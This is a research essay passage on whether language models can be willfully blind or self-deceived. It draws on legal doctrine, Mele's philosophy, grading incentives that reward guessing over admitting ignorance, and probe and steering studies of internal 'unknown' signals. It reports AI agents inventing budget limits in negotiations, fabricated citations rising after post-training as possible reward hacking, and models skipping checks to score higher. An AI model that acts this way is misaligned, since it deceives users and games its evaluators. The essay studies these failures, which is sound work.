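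The comparison with journalists looks better now than it did in 2024, since many models can search before they answer. The rest of the argument explains well who should pay, since a person defamed by a chatbot has no particular reason to care whether the cause was ignorance or avoidance. But an objective standard is designed to ignore this difference, and anyone trying to repair the model needs to know which of the two caused the error.

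Such a standard can leave out how much a person understood, as it did in the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). A man built a haystack at the edge of his land, and when his neighbor repeatedly told him that it was a fire hazard, he replied that he would chance it. His reply suggests recklessness, but the court judged him by what a reasonable person would have done, so it didn't need to decide how much he had understood. Rane (2024) discusses the case in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* and recommends reasonable behavior as a goal for AI research, arguing that the type of mistake a model makes matters as well as the number. A reasonable person asked for a birthday "only if you know" does not give three different dates. This standard would count all five of the wrong birthdays described earlier as failures, except perhaps the innocent mistake, but would not distinguish between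 them.

Ascribing intentions to the model doesn't help either. If we presume that a model intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, every skipped check counts as deliberate, because continued ignorance is a foreseeable consequence of not checking. Posner's distinction between ostriches and people who merely lack curiosity would disappear.

### Can behavior stand in for intent?

Several recent proposals try to keep the concept of intent without assuming a mind. According to Gervais and Nay, the law has always used intent to decide when obligations arise, who deserves blame and which risks need closer attention. They count willful blindness among the doctrines courts use to treat people as intending outcomes they did not consciously aim for. If this is right, the useful question about a model is whether its conduct justifies the same treatment for a particular legal purpose.

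Gervais and Nay support this with an experiment. They told an AI agent to build a small web server with a login system, then sabotaged its work in fifty trials with missing software, denied permissions, conflicting network ports and corrupted settings. The agent tried other methods and rarely just repeated a failed command. It did not switch to a different goal in any trial. They point out that courts treat this kind of persistence in a person as evidence of purpose.

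Willful blindness, though, would require a goal of staying ignorant, and the agent's persistence in building a server is mainly evidence that it had the goal of building one. When the agent gave up, it acknowledged the obstacles instead of passing off an easier task as the one it had been given, which is roughly the opposite of willful blindness. The second experiment is less reassuring. In a hundred simulated negotiations over software licenses, agents invented budget limits that were not in their instructions. But this is closer to lying than to blindness, because the agents had their real instructions in front of them.

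Gervais and Nay also list five factors that should count toward treating a system's conduct as intentional: autonomy, persistence, encouraging users to rely on it, opacity, and use in a high-risk setting. Including opacity makes sense if the aim is to stop companies from avoiding responsibility by using systems that nobody can explain. But opacity is poor evidence of intent in the model itself, because the case for intent would get stronger as we understood the model less.

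*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) ties its substitutes more closely to technical evidence. A system's goal-directedness, shown by its reward function or fine-tuning data, stands in for intent. Its ability to predict outcomes, including any risk scores or warnings in its logs, stands in for foresight, and its safety architecture stands in for care. In the birthday example, an investigator might find a reward that penalized "I don't know", a logged confidence of 3%, and no mechanism for making the system admit it doesn't know when its confidence is low. That evidence would cover most of the first, second and fifth criteria, but not the third or fourth, because a model with all these features could still run every check available to it. Mukherjee and Chang hold that an AI system cannot have a guilty mind, and instead use its features as evidence about the people who made or used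 it.

A third proposal tries to measure intentional behavior directly. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time, and coherence. They average the scores and assign the system one of five levels, from the lowest (below 1) to the highest (3.6 or more). They acknowledge that nobody has validated the test and that a system might simulate the relevant behavior during evaluation.

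Even a validated version of the test would measure how a system behaves in general, whereas willful blindness concerns a particular omission and the reason for it. A chatbot that gives a birthday in one line might score 1 for purpose, 1 for foresight, 2 for coherence and 0 for the rest. Its average of 0.8 would put it at the lowest level, even if it systematically avoided checks. An agent that spent a week drafting contracts could score 3.5 and still skip one check by accident.

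### Self-deception without a deceiver

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about people. If deceiving yourself were like deceiving someone else, you would have to know the truth and intend to make yourself believe the opposite, but knowing your own intention would seem to make the deception fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* calls this the dynamic paradox and describes it as the main problem for theories that treat self-deception as intentional.

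*Real self-deception* (Mele, 1997) avoids the paradox by dropping the requirement that self-deceivers intend to deceive themselves. On this account, a person enters self-deception in acquiring a belief if the belief is false, motivation biases how they treat the relevant evidence, this biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way, and the evidence they have supports the opposite.

Mele cites an experiment in which the psychologist Ziva Kunda had 75 women and 86 men read an article alleging that caffeine put women at risk of a serious breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, and the men showed no such pattern. When the article described only modest risks, the heavy consumers were as convinced as the other women. This is close to the fourth criterion, because the heavy consumers resisted the evidence more when accepting it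 meant believing they were at serious risk. Mele sees no need to suppose that any of the women intended to mislead themselves.

The closest parallel to willful blindness is what Mele calls selective evidence-gathering. *When Are We Self-Deceived?* (Mele, 2012) gives the example of Betty, a campaign worker who hopes her candidate is not sexist. She searches his voting record for reassurance, asks colleagues who also support him, and misses obvious evidence against him. The evidence she has might even favor her belief, because she never collected the rest. For this reason, Mele doesn't consider the fourth condition strictly necessary.

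Mele also uses a theory from psychology to explain how this can happen without a plan. People stop testing an idea when their confidence reaches a threshold, which depends on how bad it would be to accept the idea wrongly and how much effort it would take to get more evidence. Betty may need very little evidence to conclude that her candidate is innocent and a great deal to conclude that he is guilty. Training could plausibly set similar thresholds in a model, so that it says "I know this" on less evidence than it says "I don't".

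Mele's account does not require intention, but it still requires motivation. Betty hopes for something, whereas a model need not want its reward. So even if models do not need intentions, one can still object that they have no desires. I think the best reply uses Mele's distinction between motivated bias and "cold" bias, which comes from things like how vivid or easy to remember a piece of evidence is. A model that never double-checks dates, whatever the stakes, has something like a cold bias. If it checks less when an admission would be penalized more heavily, the penalty plays the role that a desire plays in Betty, whether or not the model feels anything about it.

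In a commentary published with Mele's 1997 article, José Luis Bermúdez argued that motivation alone doesn't explain biased belief, because we often want something badly without becoming biased about it. He thought people become biased when they also intend to acquire the belief. Mele had already answered a version of this argument by pointing out that whatever leads a person to form the intention in one situation and not in another might explain the bias directly. This answer works especially well for models. If a model avoids checks on coding tasks but not on history questions, that may simply be because its training penalized admissions on coding tasks.

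William Talbott's objection is harder to answer. He agreed that self-deceivers don't intend to deceive themselves, but thought that they do intentionally bias their own thinking. He thought blind mechanisms couldn't produce such resourceful behavior. When you close off one excuse, self-deceivers find another, and they are particularly good at avoiding the conclusion that they believe something because they want to. Talbott admitted that a decisive test on people was a long way off. One could try such a test on a model by forcing it to run the check it usually skips and seeing whether it then misreads the result, declares the check unreliable, or changes the subject. A fixed habit of skipping the check would not adapt in this way.

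Other critics thought that Mele's conditions were too broad. Kent Bach held that self-deceived people must repeatedly push away a truth that keeps coming to mind. A model has little opportunity to do that in a one-line answer about a birthday. Dion Scott-Kakures used the example of a hungry cat that mishears a noise as food falling into her bowl. Motivation has biased her toward a false belief, but she hardly seems self-deceived. Scott-Kakures concluded that self-deception requires reflective reasoning that the person wrongly takes to follow the evidence. Mele doubts that this is necessary, but agreed to add it to his sufficient conditions, along with a conscious belief that there is a significant chance of being wrong. A model that immediately produces a date is roughly like the cat, while a model that writes three paragraphs explaining why no check is needed would be a better candidate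 for self-deception.

The added belief about being wrong also brings self-deception closer to willful blindness, though the two still differ. Mele counts someone as believing a thing if he is more than 50% confident of it, so a buyer who is 60% confident that some goods are legitimate can be self-deceived while suspecting that they are stolen. He might escape liability under the Model Penal Code because he believes the goods are legitimate, whereas a willfully blind person needn't believe this.

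Roy Baumeister and Karen Pezza Leith, who largely agreed with Mele, warned that each step in a self-deceiver's reasoning can look plausible, so the bias appears only across many cases. In a survey that Mele cites, a quarter of high school seniors placed themselves in the top 1% for getting along with others. Most of them must have been wrong, but nobody could tell from one student's answer whether that student was. Similarly, nobody could tell from a single wrong birthday whether an AI system was biased.

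### What could "deliberate" describe?

Mele distinguishes between doing something intentionally and doing it with the intention of deceiving oneself. For example, a girl whose father has died may intentionally look at photographs of the two of them together and turn away from the ones with her brothers. She may end up wrongly believing that she was his favorite, though she was only seeking comfort. Under the two-part test, the defendant's deliberate actions must be aimed at not learning the fact. So even if Mele is right that biased processing is enough for self-deception, it isn't enough for willful blindness.

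One candidate for the missing part is the disposition that training selects. Suppose that post-training has made a model skip certain checks because skipping them raised its score. The habit then exists for a reason, in the way that a hoverfly has yellow and black stripes because birds took its ancestors for wasps and left them alone. But no hoverfly ever decided to fool a bird. If an experiment shows only that reward made skipping more common, "deliberate" fits the model about as well as it fits the hoverfly. (Unlike natural selection, training involves people who choose the scoring rule, and they may well have acted deliberately.)

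A single act by the model could come closer to willful blindness. Talbott calls an action intentional if it depends on beliefs and desires in a way that responds to evidence and reasoning, even if none of this is conscious. To look for something like this, researchers could change only the prompt, without retraining the model. Using scoring rules unlike any in its training, they could tell the model in one prompt that admitting a limitation will earn full marks on the question, and in another that it will forfeit the whole test. If the model checks more under the first rule than under the second, its behavior depends on the stated consequences, and a fixed habit can't fully explain it. If it also finds new ways around a check that it can't skip, I think it's reasonable to call the act deliberate, at least in Talbott's sense. Written reasoning that mentioned a wish to avoid the result would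 be more direct evidence, if researchers could trust it.

Sometimes neither the disposition nor the act will qualify as willful blindness. A model might skip the check at the same rate under every scoring rule, or training might have made the habit so rigid that no instruction can change it. A model that could not have run the check under any instruction had even less choice than Heredia said she had after passing the last exit.

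## Why might training reward a model for not checking?

Training can teach a model to skip checks even if no developer wants that. Replies without a check only need to score slightly higher on average.

Whether training rewards a model for not checking depends first on how developers score an honest "I don't know". Under binary grading, a right answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam that gives no marks for a blank. A student who is unsure should still guess, because a guess might be right and can't score worse than a blank.

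A small theorem shows that if a test-taker knows the grading is binary, abstaining is never its best response, whatever it believes about which answers might be right. An answer's expected score is the probability that it is right, while an abstention always scores 0, so any answer with some chance of being right does better. A model that recognized and admitted its own ignorance would therefore score below an otherwise identical model that guessed.

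Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine grade this way. The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates each reply from 1 to 10. The rating instructions suggest that an admission may rate lower than a "fair" reply containing hallucinations.

On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini by accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%.

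A benchmark score is not a training reward, though, and Kalai and colleagues concede in OpenAI's summary of the work that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a case for reforming benchmarks, Ravikumar (2026) distinguishes two ways benchmarks can influence models. Developers sometimes train on benchmark problems, which makes the scoring rule the reward. They also use benchmark results to decide which models to release, which favors models that guess even if the training reward did not. Only the first clearly meets the criterion that training produced the pattern.

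### Putting a price on wrong answers

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, telling the model the threshold, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.

To see why this works, let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

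The expected score for answering is above 0 when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering raises the model's expected score if its confidence is above the threshold and lowers it if its confidence is below. A threshold of 0.5 implies a deduction of 1 point for a wrong answer, 0.75 implies 3 points, and 0.9 implies 9. A threshold of 0 implies no deduction, which is the same as binary grading.

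For a random birthday, p is about 1/365. With a threshold of 0.5, guessing loses more than 0.99 points on average, so even a model that maximized only its score would answer "I don't know."

Some human exams have long worked like this, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues stress that the instructions should state the threshold. Otherwise, the right amount of caution would depend on an unstated penalty, and no single model could be best for every possible penalty.

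### What is a check worth?

Their argument is about whether to answer, but the same scoring can also show whether checking first is worthwhile. The following example extends their argument, using invented numbers.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The model has an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right. It can run a perfect check, which lowers the score by c and shows whether the answer is right, but not what the right answer is. If the answer fails the check, the model abstains.

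| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer without checking | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0 (binary grading) | 0.7 | 0.7 − c |
| L = 1 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.7 − c |

Under binary grading, checking lowers the model's reward by c and gains nothing, because it only turns wrong answers into admissions, and both score 0. If wrong answers carry a penalty of L, checking beats answering unchecked when c is less than 0.3L. With a penalty of 1, for example, c must be less than 0.3.

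Under binary grading, the two strategies would earn the same reward if checking took no effort, so all the pressure in the first row comes from the effort of checking. A model that skips the check for that reason is saving effort rather than avoiding the truth, so it doesn't meet the criteria for willful blindness. It would have a reason to avoid the result itself only if admitting what the check found meant losing reward that the unchecked answer would have earned.

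Training can reward a model for not checking if the check is imperfect. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and its check catches every wrong answer but also rejects a tenth of the right ones. Under binary grading, the model averages 0.7 points per question without checking. If it checks and abstains whenever its answer fails, it averages 0.63 − c, where c is the penalty for checking. Checking therefore lowers its score by 0.07 points even when c is zero.

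Training can also reward not checking if the grader makes mistakes. Several of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use language models as graders, and these may occasionally mark a bluff as correct. If the grader accepts a tenth of wrong answers, answering without a check earns 0.73, while checking and admitting failure still earns 0.7 − c. Invented references are an extreme case. Naboulsi (2026) points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that a fabricated citation looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't look it up. A model that checked whether its sources existed might then have to delete some of the citations that were earning it credit.

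Naboulsi's results also give reason to be cautious about this explanation. Across twelve openly available models, the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, but found no such pattern. Naboulsi concludes that reward may be responsible, but that the models may instead have become better at following instructions to supply citations.

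The argument has another gap, because a model could run the check, see that its answer had failed, and give the answer anyway. This would score 0.73 − c with the error-prone grader, so running the check doesn't lower the score when c is 0. In that case, avoiding the check raises the score only if running it tends to lead the model to admit the failure.

Training for honesty might create that connection. Suppose developers deduct a point whenever a model's written reasoning shows that an answer is wrong and the model gives it anyway. Checking and ignoring the result now earns 0.43 − c, checking and admitting failure earns 0.7 − c, and not checking still earns 0.73. Penalizing known falsehoods but not ignorant ones therefore makes not checking the best strategy. This resembles the worry in *Jewell* that couriers would avoid learning what they were carrying.

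### Checks that repair the answer

The check described so far can only lead to an admission, but many checks also let the model correct the mistakes it finds.

Suppose that whenever the check finds an error, the model tries again and succeeds half the time. Under binary grading, the expected reward for checking first is now 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 − c, or 0.85 − c. Checking therefore raises the expected reward if c is less than 0.15, even though wrong answers carry no penalty and admissions earn nothing.

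Binary grading encourages a model to check its answer when checking can produce the right one. DeepSeek-V3 gave the wrong number of Ds in DEEPSEEK, but Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, counts letters reliably by spelling the word out. Repeated attempts to recall an obscure birthday can't supply the date, so the same grading doesn't encourage them.

Experiments on shortening models' reasoning suggest that some rechecks are useless but others correct wrong answers. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that cutting off everything after the first candidate answer shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by up to 30% but lowered its accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. A more selective method, which used records of earlier checks to predict which new ones would be useless, shortened the reasoning by about 9% on average, and accuracy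 rose slightly.

Binary grading therefore discourages only checks that can lead to nothing but an admission, or that lead to a repair too rarely to be worth the effort. A model can't know in advance whether a particular check will lead to a repair, so training would have to teach it to rely on cues such as the type of question. The model would probably check its code, where an error message often points to a fix, but skip checks on obscure dates.

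### Three places where training could act

Training could make a model admit fewer of its limitations by weakening the inability signal, reducing the signal's influence on the answer, or making the model less likely to run a check.

The theorem about binary grading mostly concerns the signal's influence. Its ideal test-taker knows exactly how unsure it is and guesses anyway. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* by Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) quotes similar reasoning from a model trained to solve mathematics problems. The model wrote that a geometry problem seemed complicated and concluded, "Given the time constraints, I'll guess 1." It stated its doubt before answering, which is closer to recklessness than to willful blindness.

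Binary grading does not directly reward removing a model's internal signal of doubt, since a model with accurate doubts can guess just as well as one without them. But if nothing in training depends on the signal, training for another purpose might damage it by accident. Ravikumar describes work by Yin and colleagues in which training on reasoning problems disrupted the internal patterns that track whether a tool is reliable, while the patterns for general reasoning stayed stable. A model damaged in this way would not be willfully blind, because it would lack a reliable signal rather than ignore one.

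Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that language models only continue patterns of text and have no internal representation of what they know for training to damage. In their view, better incentives therefore can't teach models when to abstain. If they are right, willful blindness is also impossible, because it requires a suspicion that a model could never have.

Willful blindness would arise in the decision to run a check, and the kind of check matters. A language model does about the same amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes, whatever the computation is for. Noticing that a name is unfamiliar while reading the question therefore takes no extra time and adds nothing to the reply. The effort c is close to zero, so training has little reason to eliminate such a check to save effort. If the result goes unused, it is more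 likely that the check still runs but its result no longer influences the answer.

Written reasoning and tool calls take time and computing power, and a long check may use up the space the model needs for its answer. Some developers also penalize length directly. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) compares several ways of doing this. One cuts off any reasoning that runs past a fixed limit, such as 8,000 tokens, and another gives shorter correct replies a higher reward than longer ones.

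The paper's own method is more selective. It finds the first correct answer in the model's reasoning and deducts the share of the reply that comes after it. If the model reaches the right answer at token 800 of a 1,000-token reply and spends the rest confirming it, the deduction is 0.2. If the model's first answer is wrong and it later corrects it, the method deducts nothing for the tokens spent on the correction. The stated aim is to discourage redundant checks while allowing the model to fix its mistakes.

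A model has to decide whether to check before it knows which of these cases it is in. Take the answer with a 0.7 chance of being right again, and suppose that a check would make up a fifth of the reply. If the check can't lead to a repair, running it lowers the expected reward from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. If it can, running it earns 0.56 plus 0.3 times the chance of a successful repair. That beats 0.7 only when repairs succeed more than about 47% of the time. So even a penalty that spares useful corrections will discourage checks whose main product is an honest admission. (The experiments measured accuracy and length, so they don't show whether the trained models admitted less.)

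### Is doubt too useful to lose?

One reason training might preserve a model's sense of its own limits is that the model also needs it to solve problems. A model that can tell when it is struggling can switch methods, search the web or start again. All of these raise the chance of a right answer, so even binary grading should favor them.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) offers some indirect support. In its experiments, models trained only to judge whether their own answers were correct solved problems about as well as models trained only to produce answers, and sometimes better, with much shorter reasoning. The paper attributes the shorter reasoning to a better sense of when a solution is probably wrong and needs checking.

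This is a good argument against the idea that reward will make models blind to all their limitations, but it is weaker against selective blindness. A model may keep accurate doubts about its code, where it can act on them, and lose them about facts it cannot look up.

The argument also gives more reason to expect a model to keep its inability signal than to expect it to admit its inability to the user. A model can use its doubt to decide to search, find nothing, and then state a guess as fact. It has checked and kept the signal, but the user can still get a wrong answer, such as a wrong birthday. Kalai and colleagues note that binary grading still rewards guessing when a search fails to produce a confident answer.

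### Change the benchmarks, or just the training?

If scoring is the problem, developers could change the rewards they use in training, or the field could change the benchmarks it uses to rank models. Kalai and colleagues favor changing the benchmarks, because they think adding a few hallucination tests would accomplish little while hundreds of other benchmarks continued to reward guessing.

Ravikumar's September 2026 paper makes the case in more detail. It proposes that benchmarks score abstentions separately from wrong answers, report how often each model abstains, include problems for which declining is the correct response, and publish calibration measures alongside accuracy. Declining is correct, for example, when someone asks a model with no clock or search tool for the current time.

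Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024, deducting points for wrong answers. GPT-4o ranked second on accuracy but fell to sixth when one point was deducted for each wrong answer. That put it one place below Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. When the deduction was two points, o1-preview, the most accurate model, fell from first to fifth.

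A model that always abstained would have beaten all eight models under both penalties. This may seem a reason to reject the scoring, since nobody wants such a model. In response, Ravikumar proposes publishing the rankings for a range of thresholds instead of choosing one. A model beats constant abstention whenever its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds the threshold, so readers could see how harmful errors would have to be before a model stopped being worth consulting.

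The main objection is that developers don't need to wait for benchmark reform. Ravikumar accepts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all already used post-training to improve how their models abstain. OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so a developer will sometimes accept a lower score to get fewer errors.

Arora and colleagues, writing a month after Ravikumar, give the objection stronger support. They reward a success with 1, an error with 0, and a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know", with a value in between. If the fallback is worth 0.8, an attempt has a higher expected reward than the fallback only when its chance of success is above 0.8. This is the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues in another form, with partial credit for abstaining in place of a penalty for errors. On problems from AIME, an American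 mathematics competition, their most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The training did not require anyone to label which problems were too hard for the model.

Getting the incentives right was not enough. In a simple maze with an easy route to a safe square that earned a reward of 0.4, two standard training methods quickly produced a policy that went to the safe square every time and never tried for the goal. When the safe square earned only 0.1, one of the methods drove its use toward zero. These methods learn from differences between the outcomes of several attempts, so they have little to learn from once nearly every attempt ends the same way. Arora and colleagues solved this by changing the quantity that training maximizes, so that training still pushes the policy strongly back toward success even when successes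 have become rare.

A model can also admit ignorance too rarely for rewards to have any effect. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding admissions made no difference on open-ended mathematics questions, because the model almost never said "I don't know" and so training had nothing to reinforce. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for answers and adjusts the reward to each question. It estimates the model's chance of success beforehand and sets the basic reward for refusing at 1 minus that chance. If the model has a 20% chance of success, refusing earns 0.8 and trying earns 0.2 on average.

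Ravikumar replies that post-training helps mainly where a model already recognizes its uncertainty, citing a test in which models trained to reason were on average 24% worse at abstaining than comparable models without that training. Ravikumar would change position if post-training achieved an error rate below 10% on a benchmark of suitable unanswerable questions without any reform of scoring. The 8.9% from Arora and colleagues is low enough but doesn't meet this condition, because all AIME problems have answers.

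The objection seems mostly right on the technical question. Developers can teach a model to give up at sensible times by changing its reward, without waiting for any public benchmark to change. But benchmarks affect whether developers will want to do this. When only accuracy counts, the cautious model from Arora and colleagues scores 3.1 points lower than the one that got 79.1% of the problems wrong.

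## Do models carry an internal sign that they do not know?

A model must have an internal signal that it does not know something before training can teach it to ignore that signal. Researchers have found such signals in many models, but the signals detect unfamiliar names much more reliably than wrong answers.

In a well-known early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, then trained the model to predict from the question alone how often it would be right. Given one question it usually got right and one it usually got wrong, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, predicted a higher chance of success on the first about 86% of the time. This is an AUROC of 0.864, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

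The predictions also changed sensibly when the model was given new information. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, its estimate rose to 78%, although the training had used only questions without accompanying text.

The model might have learned which questions are hard for everyone, not which ones it could answer itself. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text, using questions that only one of them got right. Each model's predicted chance of answering correctly was about six percentage points higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right, so some of the signal was specific to the model, but not much. They also adjusted the whole model when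 training it to make these predictions. Their result therefore shows that a model can learn to predict its own failures, but not that a model without this training already carries the prediction.

### From a name to a refusal

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, already had an internal signal that separates known names from unknown ones. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of separate features, to look for features that were active for only one group.

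One feature was active on real names such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another on invented ones such as the player "Wilson Brown" and the film "20 Angry Men". Both did this across all four kinds of name. The features that generalized best were in the model's middle layers.

The "unknown" feature appears to help shut off recall as well as encourage refusal. When a name is familiar to the model, certain attention heads, the components that move information between words, carry facts about it to the position where the answer will begin. Artificially activating the "unknown" feature made those heads attend less to the name, even when the name was familiar.

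Anthropic found that the default refusal described earlier comes, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from a group of "can't answer" features that become active whenever the text looks like a user asking an assistant a question. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. If the name is familiar, "known answer" features suppress both groups. When the model was given an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, without the question-and-answer format, it filled in "pickleball".

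In one case, familiarity with a name wrongly suppressed Claude's refusal to answer. Asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. Suppressing those features strongly enough in the Karpathy case made Claude decline to name a paper by him as well.

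This mechanism doesn't look much like willful blindness. The familiar name had already weakened the internal sign of ignorance, so Claude was not ignoring a clear sign. A person who confidently misremembers a colleague's publications makes a similar mistake. Models that give a false answer while the sign is still strong are better candidates for willful blindness.

### Changing the sign to change the answer

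Steering tests whether a signal can affect behavior, which a correlation can't show. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100%, and removing the feature's direction from the model's weights cut refusals sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

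Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, got a cleaner effect in both directions with the newer Gemma-4-12B. The questions were about famous, obscure and invented Polish athletes. Without intervention, the model declined to answer questions about 24% of the famous athletes and 73% of the others. Pushing its activations toward "unfamiliar" made it decline every question about the famous athletes. Pushing them toward "familiar" eliminated refusals about the obscure and invented ones, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies instead. Equally strong pushes in random directions never produced a refusal and mostly ruined the text.

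These experiments show that familiarity can control refusal, but they are weaker evidence about whether it normally does. Brzezinka tested the steering on the same athletes used to find the direction, 42 in each group, and applied it throughout each reply rather than only before the reply began. Anthropic's interventions on Claude generally had to be much stronger than the natural activations, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to stop Claude from answering when asked about Michael Jordan.

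Steering may also change only how a reply begins. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, pushed the activations of Qwen3-1.7B toward refusal on questions it had been getting wrong. Most replies then opened like refusals, but only about a third were real refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without touching its activations, worked just as well. Pushing the activations the other way turned most refusals into false answers but left the originally correct answers intact.

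Some models carry a detectable sign that a name is unfamiliar, yet almost never decline to answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested the largest models from the Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 families. None of them refused in 1,600 answers, although a probe could distinguish real names from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. Spelling alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.79, so part of this signal may just reflect odd-looking names. To address this, the paper also compared famous athletes with obscure real ones. The Bielik models' activations separated these groups with an AUROC of at least 0.97, yet the models gave only two refusals and one hedged reply in 2,520 answers about athletes.

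A model can therefore have the internal signal without admitting that it doesn't know. This doesn't show that these models are actively avoiding the admission, because their developers may never have trained them to make it. Even Gemma-4, the one model that did refuse, declined 52–64% of the time on real people but only 3% of the time on cities, which looks like a cautious policy about biographies operating alongside the familiarity signal.

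Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 of Kazei's 784 questions, and all 147 were about events after its training data ended. It never declined a question about an obscure earlier fact, though it failed about two-thirds of those. Its refusals seem to depend on the date in the question and hardly at all on whether it can answer correctly.

### Familiar is not the same as correct

Recognizing a name is much easier than knowing facts about the person. The smallest Bielik model's activations separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of about 0.95. But when Brzezinka asked the model five times about each of 42 famous athletes, it did not get all five answers right for any of them. The largest model did so for 19. The grading was strict, and some answers were marked wrong because they were cut off. Among the famous athletes, no measure taken from the activations reliably separated right answers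 from wrong ones.

A signal of familiarity will therefore detect that a model doesn't know an obscure person's birthday, but may miss that it doesn't know a famous person's. To detect the second kind of gap, researchers need a signal that predicts correctness directly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's activations after it had read a trivia question but before it wrote anything. In three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes predicted whether the coming answer would be right, and they also worked on other sets of factual questions. They did better than the confidence the models expressed in words.

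Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* They tested probes on Gemma-3-4B, using nine collections of medical questions and five collections in which the answer is in an accompanying passage. The probes lost accuracy when applied to a new collection, and lost all predictive power when applied to the other kind of task. The table compares the paper's AUROC figures with earlier ones.

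| Study | What the signal predicts | Same kind of question | New kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Whether the model can answer | 0.86 (trivia) | 0.61 to 0.93 (story completion, code, mathematics) |
| Brzezinka, Bielik models | Whether a name is famous or invented | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 0.99 (other types of name) |
| Jafar and colleagues, medical | Whether the answer will be wrong | 0.62 | 0.56 (other medical collections) |
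| Jafar and colleagues, passages | Whether the answer will be wrong | 0.76 | 0.71 (other passage collections) |
| Jafar and colleagues, between tasks | Whether the answer will be wrong | | 0.49 to 0.50 |

Some of this loss comes from the probe itself. When Jafar and colleagues trained a probe on eight medical collections and tested it on the ninth, its average AUROC was 0.63 using all 2,560 numbers in the activations and 0.69 using 250 well-chosen ones. The larger probe had probably learned peculiarities of its training questions. Using 250 random numbers worked almost as well as using the chosen ones, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly across the activations and that there may be no single "I don't know" direction. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports similar evidence from Gemma-2-2b, where the part of the signal that carried over to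 questions about obscure subjects survived when the probe could use 256 dimensions but vanished when it had 16 or fewer.

A probe can also succeed by reading the question and ignoring what the model knows. A question that mentions a recent year is more likely to defeat the model, and any classifier could pick that up. Kazei controlled for this by comparing each probe with classifiers that had only features of the question, such as its wording, topic and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the activations improved predictions of correctness by three percentage points or less. For Llama 3.2 3B, they improved them by 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of questions, and about 81% of the probe's advantage over always guessing the commoner outcome survived a move to new questions. Size doesn't explain the difference, since a larger Qwen model did about as well as the smaller one. (Llama 3's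 post-training included a stage that taught it to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, which might.)

So researchers have to test each model separately for an inability signal. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, because outside researchers can't read the activations of the leading commercial ones.

### Asking more than once

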